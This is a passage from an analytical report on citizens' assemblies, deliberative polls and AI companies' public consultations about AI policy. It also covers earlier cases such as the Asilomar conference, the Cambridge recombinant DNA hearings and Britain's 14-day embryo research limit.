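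Only 6.8% of volunteers were right-wing. For right-wing members to make up 11.2% of the assembly, as in the survey, each right-wing volunteer would have needed about 1.7 times the chance of selection of any other volunteer. In the end, three of the 37 members who stated their politics (8.1%) were right-wing, a number so small that one refusal can noticeably change the balance.

Weighting corrects only for the traits the organiser chooses to weight. About 97% of people who received a letter did not volunteer, and the EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put some of them off answering even the survey. If people who like AI are keener to spend four days discussing it, a group that matches the public in age and education will still view AI more favourably than the public does. The questionnaire asked how people felt about AI, so the organisers could have balanced the group on those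 attitudes too, but they did not list them among their criteria.

Civic Genius used voter and tax records to send 15,000 letters in Snohomish County. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers so that people without a permanent address might hear about the panel. Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours. That is $12.50 an hour, less than Washington's minimum wage, but it let some people attend who could not have afforded to do so unpaid.

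Forty people were supposed to attend the assembly. According to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 came on the first day and 29 helped to write the final recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* still refers to 40 people deliberating. The difference matters because the 11 who were missing may have been busier or less interested than those who stayed, and because a single vote decided one of the assembly's most contested proposals.

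### Briefings and witnesses

Members then learn about the subject from written material and from experts, whom they can question. An organiser can bias this step by choosing who speaks, even if everything the members are told is true.

The main expert at the Swiss assembly was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised and partly paid for the event. He introduced the subject on the first day and spoke again on the second. The report also lists him as an organiser. Members also heard from two national politicians, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, and from Olga Baranova of the digital policy group CH++. In one of its proposals, the assembly later called for long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among the examples.

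In an exit survey that 39 members completed, they gave the EPFL team an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But members could only judge the speakers they heard, and may not have known who else the organisers could have invited. They also said they saw AI more favourably by the end. Learning about AI from any source might have had this effect, or it might have come from learning about it from an AI research centre. We can't tell which without a second group briefed by other people. Salathé may have had little influence on the request for funding, since 57% of the people who answered the original survey already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

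In Snohomish County, the speakers included computing experts from the University of Washington, a law professor, a city councillor who also works for Dell, and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway who was in town. No county employee spoke. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, but several members wondered why they couldn't question the people whose work they were writing rules for. Councilmember Nate Nehring had recommended sending IT staff. Independence seems a poor reason to exclude staff, because members could have heard from them on the first weekend and then deliberated without them.

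Al Hleileh, another speaker, praised the members for asking who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit, and what happens to residents' data when someone buys the company that holds it. His praise appears in an article that Greene Barrett wrote in partnership with Civic Marketplace, which Al Hleileh runs, so it isn't independent evidence of how well the process went.

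The choice of witnesses would matter even more for AGI. Panel members might leave expecting AGI within a few years if they heard mainly from Kokotajlo, or in about 20 years if they heard mainly from Erdil. Both are well-informed forecasters, so an organiser could invite only one of them and still accurately claim to have invited a leading expert.

### Talking in small groups

Most of the deliberation takes place at tables of about eight people, with a facilitator to keep the discussion on topic and stop confident members from dominating. The Swiss members agreed on their own ground rules, such as listening to each other and sharing speaking time, and did an exercise about unequal influence within a group. In Snohomish County, members wrote down a thought and tried it out on one other person before speaking to the table, which helps people who dislike speaking to a group. Facilitators also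 moved members between tables so they didn't spend three weekends with the same few people.

A facilitator can bias a group by deciding which remarks are off the point, as Rhodes thought hers did. The exercises can also influence members. On the second weekend in Snohomish County, members acted out scenes. In one, a person whose companion was having a heart attack couldn't get an AI phone operator to recognise the emergency. In another, a resident confronted an official about new data centres. Both scenes that KNKX describes are about AI causing trouble. A scene in which software detected a heart attack that a tired operator had missed might have left members with a different impression.

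Some members changed their minds, though in different directions. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had come to help the county get the most out of AI, said he now gave more weight to its social effects. Moralez, who calls herself a Luddite, said she could see its value for translation. These are only two people, and reporters tend to look for members with stories like these.

### Drafting and voting

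Swiss members finished their first weekend with eight groups of issues. On the third day they merged or dropped some, which left five, and formed a working group for each. On the fourth day each working group drafted proposals, some for society at large and some for politicians. The whole assembly debated them, voted where it had to choose, and watched an editor change the wording on a large screen.

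The organisers wanted two proposals of each kind for every issue, or 20 in total. The report gives the total as 20, although its English version lists only 19. The format therefore determined the number of proposals, regardless of how many good ideas the assembly had. The report also gives no vote counts, so a politician can't tell which proposals nearly everyone supported and which narrowly passed.

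Snohomish County's records of how its panel voted are much better. Members voted anonymously on their phones, and each recommendation needed 80% to pass. They approved 35 out of more than 50, and the final report also printed those that got between 50% and 80%, under the label "broad support". A screen showed the running total during voting, so people who voted late could see how the vote was going.

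A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace "an entire department or position class", fell just short of the threshold with 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, it received 23 votes and needed 24. Rhodes, who was otherwise very much against AI, explained the opposition by saying that the county could hardly pay for a system that did people's jobs and also keep paying all those people.

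Organisers choose a high threshold so that officials can't dismiss the results as the view of a faction, but this favours proposals nobody could object to. For example, the one unanimous recommendation, which most officials would say they already follow, was that the county should weigh matters such as the scale of the problem and accountability, and use AI only when it is the best solution.

### The official reply

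An authority's reply to an assembly's proposals is most useful when the authority promises it in advance and must explain each rejection. The Snohomish council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold the assembly. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the council agreed before the assembly began to formally receive its proposals and respond to them. HeraldNet expected the council to hold public hearings and then say which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why.

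Assembly members presented their report on 8 July 2026. The council then formally recognised their work (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but this doesn't commit it to any of the 35 recommendations. Councilmember Jared Mead, who had co-sponsored the assembly, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away. Some assembly members were already worried that the council would file them away.

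An authority can bias even this last step by adopting the proposals it already wanted and presenting them as the will of the people. This is easier to spot if the authority replies to every recommendation.

A university organised the Swiss assembly, and no public authority had promised to respond to its proposals. The organisers said they would publicise the proposals and explore how to bring them into later debates. That puts less pressure on politicians than the Snohomish arrangement, although an assembly that politicians didn't commission is also freer to criticise them.

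### What the two assemblies wanted

The Snohomish assembly wanted people to make all final decisions. If an algorithm's result harmed a resident, a county employee would have to check it by hand and offer an appeal. Members also wanted the county to tell residents whenever they were dealing with AI, including when staff used it to answer an email. Residents would have legal recourse if their data leaked. Auditors would check each AI system at intervals that depended on its risk. A new "human oversight board" of independent experts, residents and county employees would classify the risks and deal with problems that the assembly had no time to consider.

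That last proposal is useful because AI changes quickly, and a list of rules written in June 2026 will soon be out of date. Members had also argued over what error rate to tolerate. One group thought the county should stop using any system with a rate above 15%, and others wanted the limit closer to 5%. A single limit can't suit both a tool that suggests questions to an emergency operator and one that tidies up press releases, so it makes sense to let a board set limits by risk.

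The Swiss assembly's proposals fell under its five issues:

- **The role of the state.** A federal office would run a national AI strategy, and the government would fund research for the long term.
- **Access and education.** Schools, libraries and associations would teach people about AI, including the danger of becoming dependent on it. The government would also spend more on sport, scouting, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person.
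- **Work.** The state would tax AI providers that cause lasting job losses and adapt unemployment insurance to help people change careers.
- **Traceability.** A label would certify that a person had made a piece of work, and authors could refuse to let AI use it.
- **Responsible practice.** An independent body would audit AI for compliance with ethical standards, and a federal task force would fight AI-assisted cybercrime.

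The Swiss proposal to tax job losses goes well beyond anything that passed in Snohomish County. This may be because Swiss members were more worried about work, but they were also making proposals for a whole country, and their proposals aren't known to have needed 80% support.

None of the Swiss proposals deals directly with AI that escapes human control, although 63% of respondents to a survey before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer, 59%, were that concerned about job losses, yet members devoted one of their five issues to work and none to losing control. In their preamble, they did ask for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, and said that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

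The briefings may partly explain this. According to the report, they covered how AI works, what resources it needs, open models, digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, but didn't include loss of control as a separate topic. Members may also have thought Switzerland could do little about it alone. A panel with an open remit can't be relied on to discuss AGI unprompted, even when most of the public is worried about something close to it.

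### How a deliberative poll measures change

Stanford's deliberative poll was designed to measure how opinions changed, not to produce joint recommendations. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States took part in October 2025, with 273 others as a control group. A separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 controls.

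The poll's participants discussed proposals from the Colorado AI Act, which covers software that makes or informs decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. They considered consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use this software. The poll did not cover generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, so its subject was even further from AGI than the Swiss assembly's.

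The usual estimate of the effect of deliberation compares how far each group's answers moved between the first survey and the second:

(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

In an invented example, support for a right to appeal against an AI decision rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 61% to 65% among controls. Four points of the participants' 12-point rise probably reflect something that affected everyone, such as a news story about an unfair algorithm, so the estimated effect of taking part is 12 − 4 = 8 points.

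The subtraction is right only if both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount without the deliberation. They may not have if people who agree to deliberate also follow the news more closely than the controls, since they would then react more to the same story. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that happened to participants between the two surveys, so it can't separate the effect of talking to other citizens from the effect of reading the organiser's briefing. If a slanted briefing changed participants' opinions, that change would be counted as an effect of deliberation.

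The size of the groups limits what the poll can detect. Suppose that about half of people support a proposal and that each person's two answers have a correlation of 0.6 (a guess, but a reasonable one). The variance of one person's change is then 2 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.2/202 + 0.2/273) ≈ 0.0415.

To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, as in the calculation for Menon and Zhang's experiment. That is about 12 percentage points for the national sample. For the Colorado sample it is about 23 points, so the poll could easily miss a substantial change of opinion among the people who would live under the law.

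It was also unclear who would answer the participants. Colorado's legislature had passed the act in 2024 and then postponed enforcement from February to June 2026, as GovTech reports, so the poll took place while the law's future was still open. But a national sample has no special claim on Colorado's legislators. In December 2025 the Stanford lab co-hosted a symposium on AI with two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Ro Khanna. The Hoover Institution, another of the hosts, describes what both men thought about regulation and mentions no response from either to the poll. (The lab's separate forum with AI companies, which Stanford FSI describes, took place in November.)

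### Taiwan, Belgium and Britain

Taiwan is the best-known case of a law following an assembly on digital technology. Its digital ministry had been holding "Alignment Assemblies" on generative AI, which combined discussion sessions with Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's statements (Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*). In March 2024 the ministry held one on false information and scam advertising. Fake advertisements, often showing a celebrity's face, were cheating people out of large sums. The ministry texted invitations to random phone numbers, and about 450 people met for a day in small online groups.

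Participants favoured making platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement and holding platforms liable for losses from scam advertisements they ran. In July, four months after the public meeting, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both kinds of rule. That is very fast, and supporters of citizens' assemblies often cite the case.

It is harder to say how much the assembly contributed, because fraud was already a political priority and in 2023 Taiwan had made platforms liable for losses from some fraudulent investment advertisements. The legislature might well have extended that rule without consulting the public. The assembly may have mattered more for showing politicians that the public would support strict rules against large foreign companies than for supplying the idea. It also helped that fraud was a familiar problem, that most people were against it, and that there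 was an obvious remedy, none of which is true of AGI.

While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024, its foreign ministry convened 60 people over three weekends to say what citizens wanted from European policy on AI. The EU had already agreed the main terms of its AI Act, so the panel could have little influence on the most important law in its field, but it could still comment on how governments applied it.

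The UK People's Panel on AI had 11 members, who followed the public events around the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 and then made recommendations, including a global body to govern AI with citizens involved. Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* says the panel proved the "feasibility, utility and value" of having the public review such events, but Connected by Data organised the panel and so was judging its own work. The claim of feasibility seems fair, since the panel met and reported, but 11 people are too few to represent a country, however carefully they are chosen.

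### The Edinburgh meeting

The University of Edinburgh held a one-day event in March 2026. Its *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls the event a "stakeholder assembly". The 99 participants came from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups, along with some members of the public. They heard from experts and deliberated in a structured way, as in a citizens' assembly, but most were there because of the organisations they worked for or the subjects they knew.

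Their recommendations are more specialised than those of the Swiss or Snohomish assemblies. They wanted a legal test of public benefit before any company could use Scottish health data, clearer rules on who is responsible when AI contributes to a medical mistake, and trusts that would share the gains from new data centres with nearby communities. People who work in the health service know where such rules are missing, and a randomly chosen group would need much longer than a day to find out.

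They also asked the UK government for long-term funding to match the status of the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts. As in Lausanne, a university organised a discussion of AI and the participants recommended money for something the university runs. This is easier to excuse here because people expect stakeholders to have interests, but for the same reason the request is harder to present as the public's wish. The participants seem to have understood the difference between stakeholders and the public, since one of their main recommendations was for the UK government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

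### How many panels have discussed AGI?

The largest collection of such exercises is the Public AI Voice and Engagement (PAVE) Case Book, which researchers launched in Geneva in July 2026. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the Case Book has case studies of over 80 participatory and deliberative processes on AI from the previous five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries.

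That is an average of about 2,500 people per process. A citizens' assembly usually has a few dozen members, so the total must include some much larger exercises, such as surveys or online consultations, and not all 80 processes can have been mini-publics. The university's summary doesn't break the cases down by subject, so it doesn't show how many, if any, covered AGI, superintelligence or the timing of advanced AI.

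None of the six processes in the table above had AGI or its timing as its set question. The British panel came closest, because the summit it accompanied was about frontier AI. In Switzerland, the closest thing to a question about timing was a survey question on how likely people thought AI was to replace or deeply transform their own job or field within five years. About 34% thought it likely and 39% unlikely. They answered before hearing from any experts, so their answers don't show what they would have thought after four days of discussion.

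## What has happened when AI companies consulted the public?

AI companies have asked the public how chatbots and AI agents should behave, and Anthropic and OpenAI each changed some of their rules afterwards. No AI company is on record as having held a public deliberation on whether to build AGI, or how fast.

| Effort | Who took part | What they did | Traceable effect by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
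| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | 1,002 Americans | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals | Anthropic added one principle to Claude's rules in 2024, then replaced the whole set in 2026 |
| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI, 2023–24) | A target of at least 500 people for each of ten projects | Tried out ten ways of consulting people about AI's behaviour | OpenAI set up a team, whose 2025 survey led to some rule changes |
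| Community Forums (Meta, mostly with Stanford, since 2022) | 1,545 people in 2023 and 887 in 2024 | Took part in deliberative polls on chatbots and agents | No specific product change on record |
| Industry-wide forum (Stanford and six companies, 2025) | 503 people in the US and India | Took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents | No specific product change on record |

### Rules for Claude

Anthropic trains Claude with a method called Constitutional AI. During training, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, called a constitution, and Claude learns to give answers like the ones picked. Anthropic's staff had compiled the constitution, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave the developers an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values. The company consulted the public mainly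 for this reason.

Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample that resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region. They turned away anyone who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because people in the pilot had sent in nonsense. This was practical, but it left out a large part of the public, since only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

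Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, abuse and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. For example, it rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. It would probably also have rejected a demand that Anthropic develop AI more slowly, because the organisers had asked only for rules for a chatbot.

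Anthropic called this "online deliberation", but participants were not briefed by opposing experts and did not talk with one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding real deliberation might have produced a "more reflective public voice".

### How Polis finds agreement

The participants used Polis, an opinion-mapping tool that Taiwan's digital ministry also used. Polis shows each person short statements by other participants, and the person clicks "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each. People can also add their own statements, though in this case they first had to vote on 30. They cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, so most saw only a fraction of the statements.

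Polis then places the voters on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and sorts them into groups based on where they cluster. In Anthropic's exercise it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

To score a statement, Polis first estimates how much each group agrees with it:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. If only one person has voted and that person agreed, the estimate is 2/3 and not 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Here is an example with invented votes:

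| | Group A | Group B | Consensus score | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 179 of 198 agree: 180/200 = 0.90 | 29 of 98 agree: 30/100 = 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 | 208 of 296 (70%) |
| Statement Y | 129 of 198 agree: 130/200 = 0.65 | 64 of 98 agree: 65/100 = 0.65 | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 | 193 of 296 (65%) |

Y ranks higher although more people agree with X, because X has so little support in group B.

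Neither statement would have got into the public's constitution. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. If two groups support a statement equally, it needs just over 85% agreement in each to reach that score. If less than about 72% of either group agrees, the statement fails even if everyone in the other group supports it.

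*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring was much stricter than that, since either group could block a statement, but it protected only the groups that the software found. A minority of 5% with unusual needs would probably end up in one of the two large groups, where its objections would barely lower a statement's score.

The high bar also kept unresolved disagreements out of the public's constitution. Participants had proposed that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement met the bar, so the constitution gave the model no guidance on which should come first.

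This method does little harm when it leaves a statement off a list of chatbot rules, but it would be a serious problem if a company used it to ask about AGI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to stop or slow down. Even if 77% of each group agreed with that, the score would be 0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.59, well below the cut-off. The results would then leave out a popular view on the pace of AI, which would in practice favour carrying on as before.

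### What became of the public's constitution

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories, including disability, of a standard test of social stereotypes. The two models did about equally well in maths and language, and people who tried both judged them about equally good. None of these tests measured whether the first model followed the public's principles, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to check this.

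The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* called the experiment a success and expressed hope that companies would use such processes for their main models. Anthropic did so to a very limited extent. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights. Even so, none of the other three efforts links public input more clearly to a rule in a product that people use.

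Fortune (2026) reports that in January Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of rules with a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and outside reviewers, and credit several Claude models as co-authors. Willison (2026) counted 15 outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. They may well have improved the text, but they were not a sample of the public. It is also hard to trace the disability principle, or anything else from 2023, into a document written in such a different form.

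### OpenAI's ten experiments

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to develop ways to consult the public. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each test a method on at least 500 people. Its suggested questions included whether AI assistants should give medical advice or emotional support. OpenAI said that improving the methods mattered more than the answers, and that it did not intend the results to be binding.

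Nearly 1,000 teams applied to OpenAI's grant program for democratic input to AI. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one of the winners, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines for AI assistants that more than 72% of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But a few people in every session thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers to certain questions, whatever the reason.

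Some teams also found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. If people's views on medical advice from a chatbot are that unstable, a company that asked about AGI the week after an alarming incident might record opinions that soon changed.

OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to bring public input into its models. The team's main published result, *Collective alignment* (2025), is a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time.

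The survey probably doesn't show as much support for the rules as that figure suggests. OpenAI notes that the AI doing the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training rather than from the written rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposed changes and, after internal review, accepted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the rules on political content changed. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the changes were what they had meant.

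OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the top rules, which users and developers cannot override, include those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules most relevant to the dangers people associate with AGI. There is a case for this, since ranking chatbot answers taught the 1,000 participants nothing about how someone might misuse a model to build a weapon. But OpenAI could have briefed a smaller group on those risks. As of March 2026, it still described collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback, and it still made the final decision on any change internally.

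### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums are more deliberative than either of these, because participants receive information and talk to one another. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the October 2023 forum as a deliberative poll in which people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide AI chatbots. Social Media Today reports that most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. This was good news for Meta but gave the company little to act on.

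In October 2024, Meta asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents. One question, quoted in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". This assumes that agents should be proactive and personalised. Participants could suggest limits, but the question did not invite them to say they would prefer an agent that waited for instructions and remembered nothing about them.

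The next forum, held in November 2025 with a control group, covered AI wearables such as smart glasses and what people would accept in return for sharing their data. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), it also covered wearables ten years from now and the use of AI glasses in a hypothetical future. An AI company was therefore willing to ask ordinary people about technology that didn't exist yet, though only about wearables.

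Outsiders cannot easily find out what Meta did with the answers. Meta says it works with teams across the company so that the findings inform decisions about products and policy. Broxmeyer (2024) adds in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Neither explanation is enough for an outsider to trace a feature of Meta's AI to a forum's recommendation, though a forum might have influenced a product manager without any public record of it.

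Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, told Democracy Technologies at the time that "the commitment is very real". He has since moved to IBM. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) writes that companies and governments treated many early attempts to consult the public on AI as "nice to have", and that these were "easily siloed away from core governance". He calls Meta's programme one of the most ambitious by any private company and doesn't apply this criticism to it. He proposes making public input a regular part of governance, perhaps through a citizens' council on AI constitutions.

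### Six companies and one forum

Rose's best evidence of progress is that Meta's forums grew into a joint effort with other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 deliberative poll on AI agents, whose partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Independent groups and academics checked the briefing material for balance, and some also answered participants' questions. This was a better safeguard than the Swiss assembly had, because its main expert came from the organising institute.

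Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

These answers are useful because an engineer can add an approval step to an agent that makes payments. But the lab's account doesn't mention any company promising to add one. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said that the results underscored "the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere took them mainly as support for what it was already doing. To know whether a forum changed a company's plans, outsiders would need to see the plans from before it took place.

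Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not among the six partners. The lab planned a larger forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader discussion, but its subject was still AI agents.

### The question nobody put to the public

OpenAI seemed to promise more when it announced the grants in 2023. It said that decisions about the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", and described the grants as a step towards democratic oversight of AGI and eventually superintelligence. Two years later, its survey was still about how a chatbot should answer prompts. Huang and colleagues claimed less for their own project. They said that it did not cover companies' organisational or governance decisions, and worried that it might distract people from the need for public input on those.

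A survey by Anthropic (2026) is the closest any company has come to asking the public how fast AI should develop. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company, and one question asked what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Respondents could choose three answers. The most common choice, at 47%, was holding companies legally liable for harm, while 44% chose putting safety before growth and 27% chose slowing AI development for safety.

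The 27% leaves out any Americans who want a slowdown but think three other measures matter more. That may be why CBS News found twice as many people in favour of slowing down or stopping when it asked about speed directly. Anthropic's question also wasn't about AGI, and respondents didn't have to consider the downsides of a slowdown.

In the survey, 15% of the respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, while 43% trusted independent experts. If a company asked the public about AGI, many people would probably distrust the result unless someone else chose the question and ran the process.

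### Can a company act on a bigger question?

OpenAI said it limited its grants to how models behave because it could change a model in line with a recommendation and test it against the original. Anthropic's two constitutions allowed a similar comparison. Nobody can test a decision to build AGI this way. One company also can't make that decision for its competitors, so a panel might spend several weekends on a recommendation that its sponsor had no power to carry out.

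This is a good reason not to ask the users of one chatbot whether humanity should build AGI, but a weaker reason not to ask them how fast the company itself should move. Anthropic's training delay and 14-day waiting period in November 2026 were decisions about speed that one company could make alone. A panel could have said how long people would be willing to wait for, say, better medical research in exchange for a lower risk of losing control of AI, though it could not have worked out how many days the safety tests needed.

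Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the questions narrow. Rose argues that public anxiety is a business risk, and that consulting people can ease it and encourage them to use AI. A company that consults for this reason gains much more from learning how people want a chatbot to talk to them than from asking a question they might answer by telling the company to stop.

The consultations weren't necessarily for show. Anthropic published the raw votes and a list of its own mistakes, and OpenAI released its survey data. In its original announcement, OpenAI also said its grant winners should guard against "participation washing", or consulting people only to look democratic.

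None of the companies agreed in advance to follow the public's answers. That was sensible in 2023, since the methods were new and Anthropic's first attempts at training on a constitution produced models that apologised when someone typed "hey". It is harder to defend after three years of trials. A company that didn't want to be bound could at least promise to respond to the recommendations, as Snohomish County's council did. OpenAI came closest in 2025, when it described changes it had adopted and others it had turned down, but its own researchers had decided which of the participants' views became proposals.

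## Did early public engagement with earlier technologies shape policy?

Governments and scientists asked outsiders to help decide what to do about genetic engineering, embryo research and genetically modified (GM) crops long before AI companies consulted anyone about chatbots, and enough time has passed to see the results. Of six well-known cases, the public's influence is clearest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents with no background in biology research drew up safety rules in 1976 and the city made them law within two months. No law or regulation is known to have followed a 2008 American forum, the case where the public's influence is hardest to see.

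In every case, it is hard to tell what would have happened without the hearings. The best evidence comes from places that faced the same decision but held no hearings, and from what officials seemed likely to do before the hearings took place.

### Asilomar and Cambridge

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing "recombinant" DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and cause disease, and in 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend their work until they had assessed the hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that a committee of scientists had called for an international meeting of "involved scientists". About 140 people, mostly biologists with some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975.

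The Asilomar conference took place very early, before anyone had put recombinant DNA techniques to practical use, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975). The participants agreed that researchers should contain their experiments by working in suitably sealed laboratories and using organisms that could hardly survive outside them. According to *Asilomar Conference*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, modelled its guidelines on the participants' recommendations.

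The NIH would probably have written some rules without the conference, because researchers had already asked it for advice on the risks in 1974. The conference may have mattered more for getting scientists to accept the rules. But its agenda was how to do the experiments safely, and most attendees wanted to do them.

The public joined the debate a year later, when Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research. A local weekly newspaper ran an exposé, and the Cambridge city council held two crowded hearings, on 23 June and 7 July 1976. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that the NIH considered more dangerous. The council also voted to set up a review board.

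Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research as well as neutral citizens. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism. He appointed residents instead. Cambridge Day lists a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, an urban development scholar and a physician, and reports that nobody on the board had done biology research. It counts seven members, but *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report from the time, counts eight.

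The board's members were not chosen by lottery, but they spent more time on their task than most citizens' assemblies do. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. That is two and a half times as long as members spent on the Snohomish County assembly. The board unanimously decided that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

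The additions were practical. The National Library of Medicine notes that laboratory technicians had to have representatives on the committees overseeing the research, and that workers had to receive safety training. The City of Cambridge's ordinance (1977) also required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. The city's standards covered privately funded research too, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). The council passed the ordinance unanimously in February 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted for it.

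Without the board, Cambridge might have extended its moratorium, but more likely Harvard and MIT would eventually have gone ahead under the NIH guidelines. The board therefore probably changed the rules a little and did much more to make them acceptable to a suspicious city. GBH reports that scientists now credit the hearings with making Cambridge a world centre for biotechnology. Clear local rules may well have reassured companies, but this seems to give the hearings too much credit, since Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT.

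### The 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. In 1982 the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and human embryo research. The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human* says that the committee included health and legal experts, a social worker and a theologian as well as scientists and physicians, and that they disagreed most about the embryo research. The committee was an expert inquiry with a broad membership, not public deliberation in the way a citizens' panel is.

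In its July 1984 report, the committee proposed that researchers could use embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and that going further should be a crime. Around then the embryo develops a line of cells called the primitive streak, after which it can no longer split into twins. The committee took this as the point when an individual begins to develop.

The inquiry came after IVF had begun but long before the 14-day limit affected anyone. Embryos survived at most five or six days in the laboratory, which made the question "distinctly theoretical", according to BioNews' *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*. That remained true until 2016, so no researcher had to stop an experiment when Parliament made the limit law in 1990.

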